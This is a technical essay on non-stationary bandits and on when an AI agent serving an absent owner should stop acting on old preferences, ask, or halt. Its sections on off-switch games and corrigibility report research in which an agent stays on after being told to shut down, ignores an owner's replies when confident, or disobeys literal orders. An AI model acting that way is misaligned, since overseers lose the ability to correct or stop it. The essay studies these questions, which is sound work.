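Other algorithms discount old rewards with a forgetting factor or use a sliding window, which keeps only recent evidence. During an absence, the window's effect depends on whether the designer measures it in time or in messages. A window that covers the last 24 months will be empty two years after the owner's last message, but one that covers the last 20 messages will never lose any, because no new messages arrive to push out the old ones.

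### Algorithms that don't need to know the rate of change

The methods above work best when the algorithm knows σ or V in advance. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) credits AdSwitch, a 2018 algorithm, as the first to get close to the best possible regret without knowing how many changes to expect. AdSwitch identifies the best arm, keeps playing it, and periodically tests the others for changes.

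Their own algorithm ignores changes that don't affect which arm is best. By the same standard, an owner growing fonder of A, or losing interest in a charity that was already in last place, shouldn't count as a change. If the best arm changes S times, the algorithm's regret is of order √(KT(S + 1)), up to logarithmic factors, even without being given S. It schedules tests of rejected arms at random, with long tests rarer than short ones because a longer test can detect a smaller change.

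*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2022) ignores changes of best arm that are too brief to matter. It treats an arm as safe until its total loss over some stretch of L rounds reaches √(KL), where K is the number of arms, and counts a significant shift only when no safe arm is left. With two arms, if B becomes better than A by 0.1 per round, A stays safe for 200 rounds, so an algorithm that kept playing A through a shorter reversal would lose little.

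All of these algorithms learn about change by continuing to test arms. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that testing loses some reward even when rewards contain no noise, because a rejected arm can improve without any change in the current favorite. If the algorithm knows that no arm's reward will move by more than some total amount, it can look at every arm once, exactly, and permanently reject any that is behind by more than twice that amount, since such an arm can never catch up.

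An agent could use this result during an absence because it requires no further feedback. If the agent knew that the owner's valuation of each charity would move by at most 0.2, a lead of more than 0.4 would settle the choice until the owner returned. Few agents will have such a guarantee. Zhang also proves that a single policy that isn't given a limit can't always match the regret achievable when the limit is known. Its regret can be larger by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4), which is about ten at 10,000 rounds per arm, ignoring constants.

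Other results also depend on advance knowledge. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) gives an algorithm that does well against both a fixed benchmark and a changing one, but it needs the number of changes as an input. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) covers arms with shared features, so a reward from one arm is also evidence about others. Its near-optimal guarantee requires a known limit on total change.

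### Information that expires

Most of these methods try to estimate current rewards better and then explore in the usual way. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) argues that exploration should also depend on how long the information will stay useful.

In their main example, a player tosses one of two coins each round and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. Each round, there is a 99% chance that someone swaps the second coin for another from the bag. One toss reveals which kind the second coin is, but that coin will almost certainly be replaced before the next round. The best policy is always to toss the first coin, which earns 99 cents a round on average.

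Thompson sampling, a widely used algorithm, does much worse. In each round it draws a guess for each coin from its posterior and tosses the coin with the higher guess. The guess for the first coin is always 0.99, but the guess for the second is 1 at least 49.5% of the time, so the algorithm tosses the second coin in about half the rounds and earns at most 75 cents a round. In a version with many swapped coins, only 1% of which land heads, at least one guess is nearly always 1, and the algorithm earns at most 2 cents a round.

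Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, which instead draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards. It estimates each arm's current reward given that future and picks the arm with the highest estimate. Future tosses of the second coin reveal little about the present toss, so the coin's estimate stays between 0.245 and 0.755 and never exceeds 0.99. If nobody ever swapped the coin, its future tosses would reveal its type, and predictive sampling would behave exactly like Thompson sampling. In simulations, predictive sampling outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment that Liu and colleagues tried.

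Trying the second coin costs 49 cents on average. Half the time it lands heads, and the player then gains one cent a round over the first coin until a round lands tails and loses 99 cents relative to the first coin. To break even, a run has to continue for about 197 more heads on average, so the information lasts long enough to make the coin worth trying only if the chance of a swap is below about 1% a round.

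### What to ask before an absence

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can ask one question before its owner leaves for a year. Suppose that each month the agent will choose once between two charities and once between two restaurants. It has no idea which the owner prefers in either case. The margin by which the owner prefers one option to the other has a baseline mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for both choices. Both margins drift back towards the population average, with a half-life of twelve months for charities and one month for restaurants.

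A blind choice is right half the time. If the agent learns a margin exactly and always chooses the option that looks better, its expected gain over a blind choice in month t is 0.40 × e^(−κt). Over the year, this gain adds up to 3.4 for the charity question and 0.4 for the restaurant question. Even if the restaurant margin had a standard deviation of 3, the restaurant question would be worth only 1.2, so an agent that asked about whatever it was most uncertain about would pick the less valuable question.

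The timing of the decisions matters too. If the only choice left to make were tomorrow's dinner, the agent should ask about restaurants.

The agent can also word its question so that the answer stays accurate for longer. For example, it can ask "Which charity do you usually prefer?" to learn the owner's long-run average preference, because the answer to "Which do you prefer today?" partly reflects a mood. Asking what would change the owner's mind may be even more useful, because the agent can watch for those events while the owner is away.

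### What counts as a change

Researchers usually call a bandit non-stationary if its reward distributions change over time. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, object that this definition can classify the same problem as both stationary and non-stationary. In their example, one arm pays a dollar with probability 0.8. The other arm's probability of paying is reset each round to 0 or 1, with equal chances. Its distribution seems to change constantly, but the player can't distinguish this arm from a fair coin, whose distribution never changes.

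Dynamic regret is misleading in this example. Someone who could see the second arm's probability before each round would earn 90 cents a round, but a real player can earn at most 80 cents, by always choosing the first arm. The best possible policy therefore has a regret of 10 cents a round forever. Liu and colleagues instead call a bandit stationary if the distribution of rewards from a sequence of choices doesn't depend on when the player makes them.

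Trella, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits*, raise a similar objection for a problem where a hidden state, such as a user's engagement with a health app, affects every reward. They consider it unfair to compare an algorithm with someone who sees the hidden state, so their benchmark uses information about how the state tends to move but not its current value.

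An owner's moods raise the same problem. If the owner unpredictably favors A on some days and B on others, even the best possible agent will look bad compared with one that can read the owner's mind. A fairer benchmark is an agent that knows everything the agent being judged could have learned before contact ended, and that correctly models how the owner's preferences change.

### Learning from comparisons

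An owner may find it easier to say which of two options is better than to rate either one. Dueling bandits model this kind of feedback. The learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−margin))

It distinguishes average regret, which counts the shortfall of both arms, from weak regret, which counts only the shortfall of the better one. Weak regret seems more suitable when the owner looks at two proposals and gets the one they choose.

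Recent work also covers preferences that change. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025), an adversary may change them between episodes, and the best possible regret still grows only as the two-thirds power of the number of episodes. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) extends guarantees for changing objectives to learners that see only comparisons, and gives evolving user preferences as one application.

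Comparisons are a poor way to detect drift early when a preference is strong. If the owner's margin for A over B falls from 4 to 3, the chance that they pick B rises only from 2% to 5%, so the agent would need many answers to notice. It would learn more by comparing options the owner values more equally, for example by asking whether they would still choose A if B received twice as much money.

### No rewards and no second chances

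Ordinary bandit algorithms see a reward after every choice. An agent with an absent owner sees only that the payment went through. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a problem between these extremes, in which the algorithm chooses an arm every round but can see its reward only M times in total. The best achievable regret is of order

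(KV/M)^(1/3) × T

up to logarithmic factors, so an agent with an eighth as many looks has twice the regret. Part of the regret comes from errors in what the algorithm learned, and part from changes since it last looked.

Li and Li's algorithm spreads its M looks almost evenly over T rounds and makes gaps longer than T/√M rounds unlikely. With 10,000 rounds and 2,500 looks, gaps longer than 200 rounds are unlikely. But an agent whose principal is absent can't choose when to look, as the algorithm does, so it can't shorten the gap. The formula provides no guarantee when there are no looks at all.

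Average regret also treats all losses as recoverable. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of a disaster such as selling the owner's house against their wishes, has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster throughout. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up rewards, and lets the agent ask a mentor for help. It proves that, in general, an algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, an algorithm can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor.

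*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this work. Its agent acts alone when a situation resembles one it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. An agent whose owner is absent could still recognize an unfamiliar situation, but nobody would answer its question. Checking whether a situation is familiar also can't detect a change in the owner's preferences.

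## When should the agent stop acting on its estimate?

If the owner's margin follows a symmetric random walk, its expected value stays at m however long the owner is away. If payoffs are also linear, so that a margin twice as large matters twice as much, the expected advantage of paying charity A stays at m too. Growing uncertainty alone is then never a reason for the agent to stop acting on its estimate.

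This also holds outside random walks. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that if an agent is unsure of its reward and can't learn anything more, it can replace the range of possible rewards with their average and behave exactly as before.

The agent therefore needs some further reason to stop. Mean reversion can supply one, since it can eventually switch the best guess to B.

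Losses may also matter more than gains. Suppose the alternative to paying A is to keep the money, which counts as zero, and the owner minds a mistaken payment w times as much as they would value a correct one of the same size. Let L be the expected loss from paying A. Gains minus losses average m, so the expected gain is m + L, and the agent should stop once wL exceeds m + L, or

L > m/(w − 1)

In the donation example (m = 1, s = 0.5, q = 0.3), this happens after 12 years if w = 2, after 25 months if w = 5 and after 11 months if w = 10. An agent that stopped after one month of silence would be treating a mistaken payment as about a hundred times as bad as a correct one is good.

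The agent also has reason to stop when it can ask the owner or can't undo what it is about to do. Both reasons depend on how useful the owner's answer would be.

### The value of asking

Let θ be the owner's present margin, with the alternative to A again worth zero. An agent that doesn't ask picks whichever option looks better on average, and gets max(E[θ], 0). If it asks and the owner answers correctly, it pays A only when θ is positive, and gets E[max(θ, 0)] on average. The difference is

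value of asking = E[max(θ, 0)] − max(E[θ], 0)

For a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, the first term is m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s), and the difference simplifies to

s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

When m is positive, this equals the expected loss from paying A without asking, because a correct answer prevents exactly that loss. In the donation example, it is 0.004 at last contact, 0.058 after six months and 0.12 after twelve. If the loss from interrupting the owner is 0.05 on the same scale, asking becomes worthwhile between the fifth and sixth months, even if only one month's payment is counted.

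For a stronger preference, when the agent should stop acting on its estimate depends mostly on how it assumes preferences change. With a margin of 2 and the same cost, it would stop after 19 months if it assumes a random walk, but after less than three months if it assumes full-redraw jumps with a hazard of 0.05.

The owner's answer also helps with later payments. Under a random walk, it remains the best guess for every later month, so it is worth as much to each later payment as to today's. Suppose the agent's last two payments are in months 3 and 4. Asking in month 3 is worth 0.027 for each payment, or 0.054 in total, which justifies a cost of 0.05 even though neither payment would justify it alone.

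If the agent can ask as often as it likes, it should therefore ask no later than the date based on a single payment. Asking a month sooner adds at most one question, and often the agent won't need to ask again so soon.

If the agent can ask the principal only once, it may do better to wait. In this example, with twelve monthly payments to make, the best time to ask is just before the seventh. Asking then improves the six remaining payments by 0.069 each, whereas asking before the first would improve all twelve by only 0.010 each.

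### The off-switch game

The formula for the value of asking also appears in research on whether AI systems would let people turn them off. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human, U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], so the robot's incentive to wait is the value of asking. This incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

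The agent's incentive to accept correction grows during an absence if it allows for drift in its owner's preferences. In the donation example, the incentive is nearly thirty times larger after a year than at last contact. An agent that treats those preferences as fixed would have no more incentive to accept correction after a year than on the first day.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, so making the agent artificially unsure of itself is no solution. Too little uncertainty makes the robot hard to correct. Too much makes it ineffective, and the resulting loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

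The basic game assumes that asking has no downside. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post about the wider family of models that includes the game, drops that assumption and finds that the best agent will sometimes act without asking. Its example is a household robot that seeks approval before picking up a mug or touching a cushion, which would be safe but practically useless.

The post also considers a game of a hundred rounds in which the human rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this proposal was bad, but it may expect another to be good, so it has a reason to stay on. The post suggests giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. Similarly, an owner who answers "no" to a question about charity A could mean "not A" or "stop giving altogether", so the agent should offer both replies.

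Owners also make mistakes, so asking them is not always better than acting. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Proposing the booking and obeying the reply is worth 40.5 on average if the reply is always right, but less than 40 if more than about 1.2% of replies are wrong.

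The general condition follows from the same quantities as before. If a fraction ε of replies are wrong, obeying them beats acting alone only when

ε < L/(m + 2L)

For the hotel, L is 0.5 and m is 40, which gives Neth's 1.2%. For the donation, the limit is 0.4% at last contact, 5% after six months and 10% after a year. The agent should therefore tolerate more mistakes in the owner's answers as its knowledge gets older.

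Neth distinguishes obeying an answer from learning from it. An agent that can ignore the reply can't expect to do worse by hearing it, provided that asking is free and the agent updates and chooses rationally. But if the agent is confident enough, it will act the same way whatever the owner says. In the hotel example this happens when 2% of replies are wrong, so the agent gains nothing by asking. Whether it is reasonable to ignore the owner depends on whether the agent's confidence was justified, and Neth argues that specifying the right starting beliefs about people's preferences may be as hard as specifying the preferences themselves. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had already objected that a robot should accept correction even when its program contains errors.

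Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are more favorable to disobedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They show that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. They still suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience, partly because a robot may have the wrong model of what people care about.

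After a long absence, the owner may also know less than the agent about the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is "legacy" (made for 1.0) or "modern" (made for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely.

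| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

*Payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth zero.*

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because legacy code does little harm on the wrong version.

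The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, because it then loses nothing by leaving the decision to the user. The donation agent should therefore report what it has learned about both charities before asking an owner who has missed a year of news, "Shall I keep paying A?" The effect of a partial briefing is less predictable. Garber and colleagues also found cases where having a better-informed human or allowing limited communication made the best assistant defer less.

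All of these incentives come from uncertainty about preferences, so they vanish if the agent becomes certain. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proposal by Nayebi that ranks the agent's objectives in a strict order instead of relying on this uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* itself studies when to use limited human oversight, without trying to infer what the human wants.

### A limit on the chance of error

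Some owners can't put a price on an interruption but can say what chance of error they would accept. Call that limit p, and let z be the number of standard deviations that leaves a share p of the bell curve in one tail (about 1.28 for 10%). Under a random walk, the chance that the owner prefers B reaches p when the mean is exactly z standard deviations above zero:

m/√(s² + q²t) = z

Solving for t gives the stopping time:

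t = ((m/z)² − s²)/q²

In the donation example, a 10% limit again gives four months. A negative answer means the agent was already over the limit at last contact, as it would be here with a 2% limit. With s = 0, the formula has the same form as the rule Slivkins and Upfal's bandit algorithm uses for unseen arms.

If preferences jump instead, and the original preference was strong and the baseline is evenly split, the stopping time is

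t = −ln(1 − 2p)/λ

| Highest acceptable chance of error | Random walk, margin 1 | Random walk, margin 2 | Jumps, strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 months | 14 months | 2.1 months |
| 10% | 4.0 months | 24 months | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 13 months | 60 months | 10 months |
| 30% | 38 months | 159 months | 18 months |

*Calculated with s = 0.5 and q = 0.3 for the random walk, and λ = 0.05 for jumps.*

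A fixed limit doesn't account for the stakes. If each payment mattered a hundred times as much, an agent following the 10% rule would still wait four months before asking, even though a question costing 0.05 would be worth asking at once.

### How often to check in

Many decisions involve choosing an amount, so the agent can be wrong by a little or a lot. Suppose the agent sets the size of the monthly donation, and a mistake of x dollars costs the owner kx² per month. If the owner's ideal amount follows a random walk and each check reveals it exactly, the expected squared error t months after a check is q²t. It averages q²T/2 over an interval of T months. If each check costs c, the total cost per month is

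kq²T/2 + c/T

The first term rises with T and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(kq²))

For example, suppose the ideal amount typically moves by $5 in a month, being wrong by $10 costs the owner the equivalent of $1 a month (so k = 0.01), and each check takes $8 worth of the owner's time. The agent should check every eight months, at a total cost of $2 a month. The interval should double if checks cost four times as much, and halve if the ideal amount typically moves by $10 in a month instead of $5.

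A fixed schedule wastes checks when the owner's preferences haven't changed and misses large changes between checks. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, study a better method for a sensor that reports to a distant receiver. The sensor continuously observes a Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk, but it can send only a limited number of reports, and each takes a random time to arrive.

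They prove that the sensor should report when the process has moved by a fixed amount since the last report. When delays are short or reports are infrequent, this gives a third of the average squared error of regular reports sent at the same average rate. When delays are significant, the sensor should never take a new sample before the previous one has arrived. Even if the number of reports is unlimited, waiting a while between them usually lowers the error.

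Only the owner can follow this rule, because the agent can't see an absent owner's preferences change. Before leaving, the owner could agree to write whenever their ideal donation has moved by about $19. In the example above, if a message costs the owner the same $8, they would write every 14 months on average, and the total cost would fall from $2 a month to about $1.15.

Such an agreement also makes silence informative, though Sun and colleagues don't include this evidence in their receiver's estimate. Suppose the agent knows that the owner prefers A to B by a margin of exactly 1, and the owner promises to write as soon as that margin has changed by 1. As long as the owner keeps the promise, silence rules out a preference for B. Without the promise, there would be a 17% chance that the owner preferred B after a year. But an owner who is ill or has no signal will also be silent, and people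 may not notice gradual changes in their own preferences, so the agent should probably also schedule occasional checks.

### Checks during a task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested when software agents should ask for confirmation. They studied agents that make mistakes in carrying out instructions, rather than agents with outdated instructions, but in both cases one early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it.

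Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and converting invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result looked wrong, participants usually went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses checkpoints by minimizing the expected time for checking, finding errors and redoing work. In one example, an agent's five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the agent should stop for checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, because the last two steps are reliable enough to run together.

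The main experiment compared these checkpoints with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people each used both methods for online shopping, photo editing and a cooking game. The agents were simulated, with errors planted early, midway or late.

| | Check at the end | Model's checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 264.7 seconds | 228.9 seconds |
| Participants who preferred it | 15% | 81% |

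The model's checkpoints reduced the time by 13.5% overall. The reduction was about 29% when the error came early and only about 2% when it came midway. When the error came late, the checkpoints increased the time by 4.5%.

The overall time saving would probably be smaller in practice, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks could only slow those runs down. The rates also came from agents of the time, and the model schedules fewer checks for more reliable agents.

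The results suggest that an agent should ask about outdated preferences before starting work that depends on them. An agent planning a year of donations around animal charities should confirm that choice before it researches forty shelters. Zhou and colleagues count only lost time, but no amount of extra time can undo some mistakes, such as permanently deleting a file. They suggest that future versions add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

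### When nobody can answer

If the owner cannot be reached at all, the value of asking becomes the value of waiting for their return. Suppose a single payment is due after a year of silence. Paying A is worth 1 on average. If the agent holds the money and the owner returns soon afterwards to decide, the payment is worth 1.12, less any value lost to the delay. Holding is therefore better if the delay destroys less than 11% of the payment's value. If the payment were due at last contact, the limit would be only 0.4%. Waiting loses little value for a building fund that will still need money next spring, but a lot for earthquake relief.

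The agent can also limit itself to work the owner could reverse, such as making monthly payments without signing a five-year pledge. Reversible arrangements usually come with worse terms. Suppose charity A offers to add a bonus to every payment under the pledge, and the owner will return after a year and choose once between continuing and stopping. Based on the information from the last contact, 60 monthly payments without the pledge are worth 65.9 on average, because the owner's choice improves the last 48. The pledge is better only if the bonus exceeds about 10%. The bonus would have to be larger if the owner would reconsider more than once.

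Narrowing the agent's scope means that it stops making some decisions and continues making others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when someone should delegate to an agent whose values differ from their own. Delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement, and even a principal with identical values must be willing to defer to the agent's expectations about everything. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement, because the agent's better information or wider range of options can make up for some disagreement.

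In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, so opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob can rule out one wrong value before deciding, but he gets either 4 more or 3 less than Alice from any box he opens. Leaving the choice to Bob earns Alice an average of 1.92 over the twelve equally likely cases. Bob's information almost makes up for his different interests, and if they were slightly closer to Alice's, she would do better to let him choose.

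Herrmann and colleagues don't model change over time, but an agent with old information resembles one with different values, because it pursues what its owner used to want. Suppose it handles three decisions with margins of 0.5, 1 and 2, all with s = 0.5 and q = 0.3, and the owner minds mistakes five times as much as they value correct choices. After a year, acting on the weakest preference has an expected value of −0.5, while acting on the other two is still worth 0.5 and 1.9. Stopping all three would avoid the expected loss of 0.5 but give up 2.4. To stop acting on just the weakest preference, the agent needs a record of how strong each one was, which a list of instructions often won't include.

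Owners can also set a default before they leave, such as "If you haven't heard from me for six months, split the money between the charities." This lets them account for things the agent can't see, such as how often they change their minds and how much they would regret a mistake. But the default is itself an old instruction, and an owner who underestimates how much they will change may choose a bad default. When the owner's expected margin is 1, splitting the money gives up half of A's expected advantage but also halves the loss if the owner has switched.

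Halting completely is the easiest rule to follow and to check. In the donation example, it gives up an expected value of 1 every month, and under a random walk that monthly loss is as large after five years as on the first day. Halting can also cause harm, for example if an agent stops paying an insurance premium and the policy lapses. It makes the most sense when mistakes are much worse than missed opportunities, or when the agent no longer has permission to act.

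### When authority lapses

Under the Massachusetts statute, a durable power of attorney doesn't lapse with time alone, so a principal who wants one to expire must put an end date in the document. Events can also end an agent's authority. Under the 2006 model act, a power ends once its purpose is accomplished. If the agent is the principal's spouse, their authority ends when either of them files for divorce, unless the document says otherwise. Like an event-based hazard, the divorce rule treats one event as a strong sign that the principal's wishes have changed, and it applies even if the principal never says so. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a software agent's mandate records authority, scope, consent and accountability as well as preferences. An agent whose mandate has expired should therefore stop even if it is nearly certain what its owner wants.

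## What if the assumed rate of change is wrong?

In the donation example, an agent with a 10% limit on the chance of error stops after about four months if it assumes a drift of q = 0.3. With q = 0.15 it would stop after 16 months, and with q = 0.6 after one. The stopping time is inversely proportional to q², so a twofold error in q causes a fourfold error in the time. If the true value is 0.3, an agent that assumed 0.15 will have a 22% chance of error by the time it stops.

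An error in the assumed rate matters somewhat less when preferences change in jumps. For a strong preference and a small limit p, the stopping time is roughly 2p/λ, where λ is the hazard, so halving the hazard only doubles the stopping time. With a 10% limit, hazards of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 a month give stopping times of about 9, 4.5 and 2 months.

A wrong rate matters less for an agent that weighs costs than for one that obeys a fixed limit. The agent that chose the size of the donation checked every eight months, at a total cost of $2 a month. If it had doubled q by mistake, it would have checked every four months, and if it had halved q, every 16. Either mistake raises the total only to $2.50 a month, because the extra $1 from interruptions (if it checks too often) or errors (if it checks too rarely) is partly offset by a $0.50 saving on the other.

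### Where the rate can come from

While the principal is absent, the agent gets no evidence to correct a wrong rate of change, so the rate has to come from earlier contact, from other people or from a prior.

Earlier contact with the owner gives the agent only a rough estimate of the rate of change. Suppose the agent saw 24 monthly moves in the owner's margin, without any noise, and estimated q as 0.3. The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.23 to 0.42, so the stopping time could be anywhere from 2 to 6.5 months. The rate of jumps is even harder to estimate. An owner with a hazard of 0.125 a month, or one jump every eight months on average, has a 5% chance of going two years without any.

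*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses the method of Wilson and colleagues to learn the hazard of a bandit problem, treating each period as a coin toss that comes up "change" or "no change". Its version for independent arms learns a separate hazard for each arm. Applied to an owner's preferences, this would mean learning one hazard for charities and another for restaurants, each from fewer observations.

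Noisy observations make it harder to estimate the rate of change. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) studies how people and animals could learn both how fast something changes and how noisy their observations of it are. Faster change and more noise both make observations more surprising, but faster change strengthens the correlation between consecutive observations, while noise weakens it. A learner that fails to recognize noise will attribute it to change, which Piray and Daw suggest may happen in anxiety.

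Their model also shows how an agent could have the wrong rate for years without making worse guesses. The weight that a Kalman filter gives to a new observation is

weight = (old variance + drift) / (old variance + drift + noise)

If an agent overestimates both drift and noise by a factor of two, its variance settles at twice the correct level, but the weight it gives each message is unchanged. While the owner is in touch, its best guesses are therefore the same as those of an agent with the right numbers. The only sign of the error is that the owner's messages differ from its predictions by less than it expects. Once contact stops, it starts with a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.25 and adds 0.18 a month instead of 0.09, so it reaches the 10% limit in under three weeks rather than four months.

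### Borrowing from other people

An agent that serves many owners can use a hierarchical model, in which each owner has their own rate of change and the agent estimates the distribution of those rates from all the owners' records. An owner's estimated rate starts close to the average and moves toward the rate their own record suggests as their history grows.

Suppose owners' hazards follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 4 and a rate of 80 months, so the average is 0.05 per month. A fickle owner with a true hazard of 0.25 changes their mind six times in 24 months. Under the counting rule for gamma distributions, the agent estimates this owner's hazard as (4 + 6)/(80 + 24), or 0.096. With a strong preference and a 10% limit, the agent stops after 2.3 months, when the real chance of error is 22%. For a very steady owner, with a hazard of 0.005 and no changes in two years, the estimate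 is 0.038. The agent interrupts this owner after six months, although it could have waited nearly four years.

Combining individual and group records can pull exceptional individuals too far towards the average. Statisticians call this the Clemente problem, after the baseball player Roberto Clemente, who hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats in 1970, when the average of 18 players was .265. The usual method moved every player the same proportion of the way towards the average and predicted .290 for Clemente, who went on to hit .346. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, point out that assuming a wider spread of ability doesn't solve this, because it weakens the pull on everyone equally. They replace the normal distribution of ability with one that has heavier tails. This makes exceptional players more plausible in advance,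 so the method pulls ordinary players towards the average but largely leaves extreme ones alone.

An agent could do the same with rates of change, but an extreme record doesn't prove that someone is exceptional. In the same data, a player named Munson had the second-worst start, at .178, and then the second-best average for the rest of the season, at .316. Similarly, an owner who changes their mind three times in one month may be steady afterwards.

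### Learning the rate from surprises

Glicko-2, Glickman's second rating system, estimates a separate rate of change for each chess player. It stores this rate as a volatility, σ, alongside the player's rating and deviation. In each period without games, the variance of the player's rating grows by σ². The original Glicko system also increases the variance, but it uses the same constant for every player. New players usually start with σ = 0.06, which is about 10 rating points a period.

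The volatility can change only when the player competes again. The system then works out Δ, the improvement that the new results suggest, and compares its square with what it expected. In the formula given in doc.surf's *glicko rating system*, slightly rearranged, the new volatility σ′ satisfies

ln(σ′²/σ²)/τ² = σ′²(Δ² − φ² − v − σ′²) / [2(φ² + v + σ′²)²]

Here φ² is the variance of the rating before the games and v is the variance that comes from luck in the games. The volatility rises if Δ² is larger than the expected total and falls if it is smaller. The constant τ limits how much the volatility can change. Glickman advises choosing a τ between 0.3 and 1.2 by testing which value predicts results best, and the code comments in gno.land's *glicko2.gno* repeat this advice.

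In practice, the volatility changes very little. If a player with a rating deviation of 50 wins 13 of 15 games against equally rated opponents of known strength, the score differs from the expected one by about two and a half times the typical amount. Yet σ rises only from 0.0600 to 0.0602 with τ = 0.5, and to 0.0612 with τ = 1.2. Such a small change is reasonable because the luck in 15 games contributes over 70 times as much variance as one period of drift. Glickman recommends an average of at least 10 to 15 games per player in each period, according to HexDocs' *Exglicko2*, but few owners will answer that many questions a month.

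Glicko-2 also compares the surprise with only one period's drift, however long the player was away. An absent owner's first reliable answer is evidence about drift over the whole absence, which can be much more informative about the rate. Suppose the agent thinks q is equally likely to be 0.15, 0.3 or 0.6, and after a year it learns the owner's present margin exactly. The probability that q is 0.6 falls from 33% to 17% if the margin is still 1, but rises to 73% if the margin is now −1.5.

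A single answer from the principal can still mislead the agent. *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* (2018) addresses how to tell an isolated surprise from a lasting change. According to its introduction, forgetting good evidence because of a fluke can be very damaging. A surprise is more likely to be a fluke after a long stable period, so the filter takes past stability into account.

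People can also manipulate a learned rate. Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, describe how players can "farm" volatility in Glicko-2 by alternating very strong and very weak performances. The high volatility then magnifies their gains when they start playing honestly. Players discovered such exploits in *Pokémon Go* and in TopCoder programming contests. Someone who sent an agent contradictory messages in its owner's name could make it distrust everything it knew, even though the owner has no rating to inflate.

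Another approach is to raise the assumed rate of change before anything surprising happens. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, increase a team's rating deviation and volatility at known turning points, such as the start of a season or the end of a transfer window. Event-based hazards similarly raise the rate when an owner marries or moves abroad.

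### Averaging over rates and models

An agent that is unsure of the rate can calculate the chance of error under each plausible value and average the results. The table does this for a margin of 2, with q equally likely to be 0.15, 0.3 or 0.6. The third column uses a single rate of about 0.4, which adds the same variance each month as the three rates do on average.

| Highest acceptable chance of error | Middle rate only (q = 0.3) | Single rate with the same average variance | Average over the three rates | Worst case (q = 0.6) |
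|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 1.4 months |
| 5% | 14 months | 7.8 months | 7.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 10% | 24 months | 14 months | 18 months | 6.1 months |
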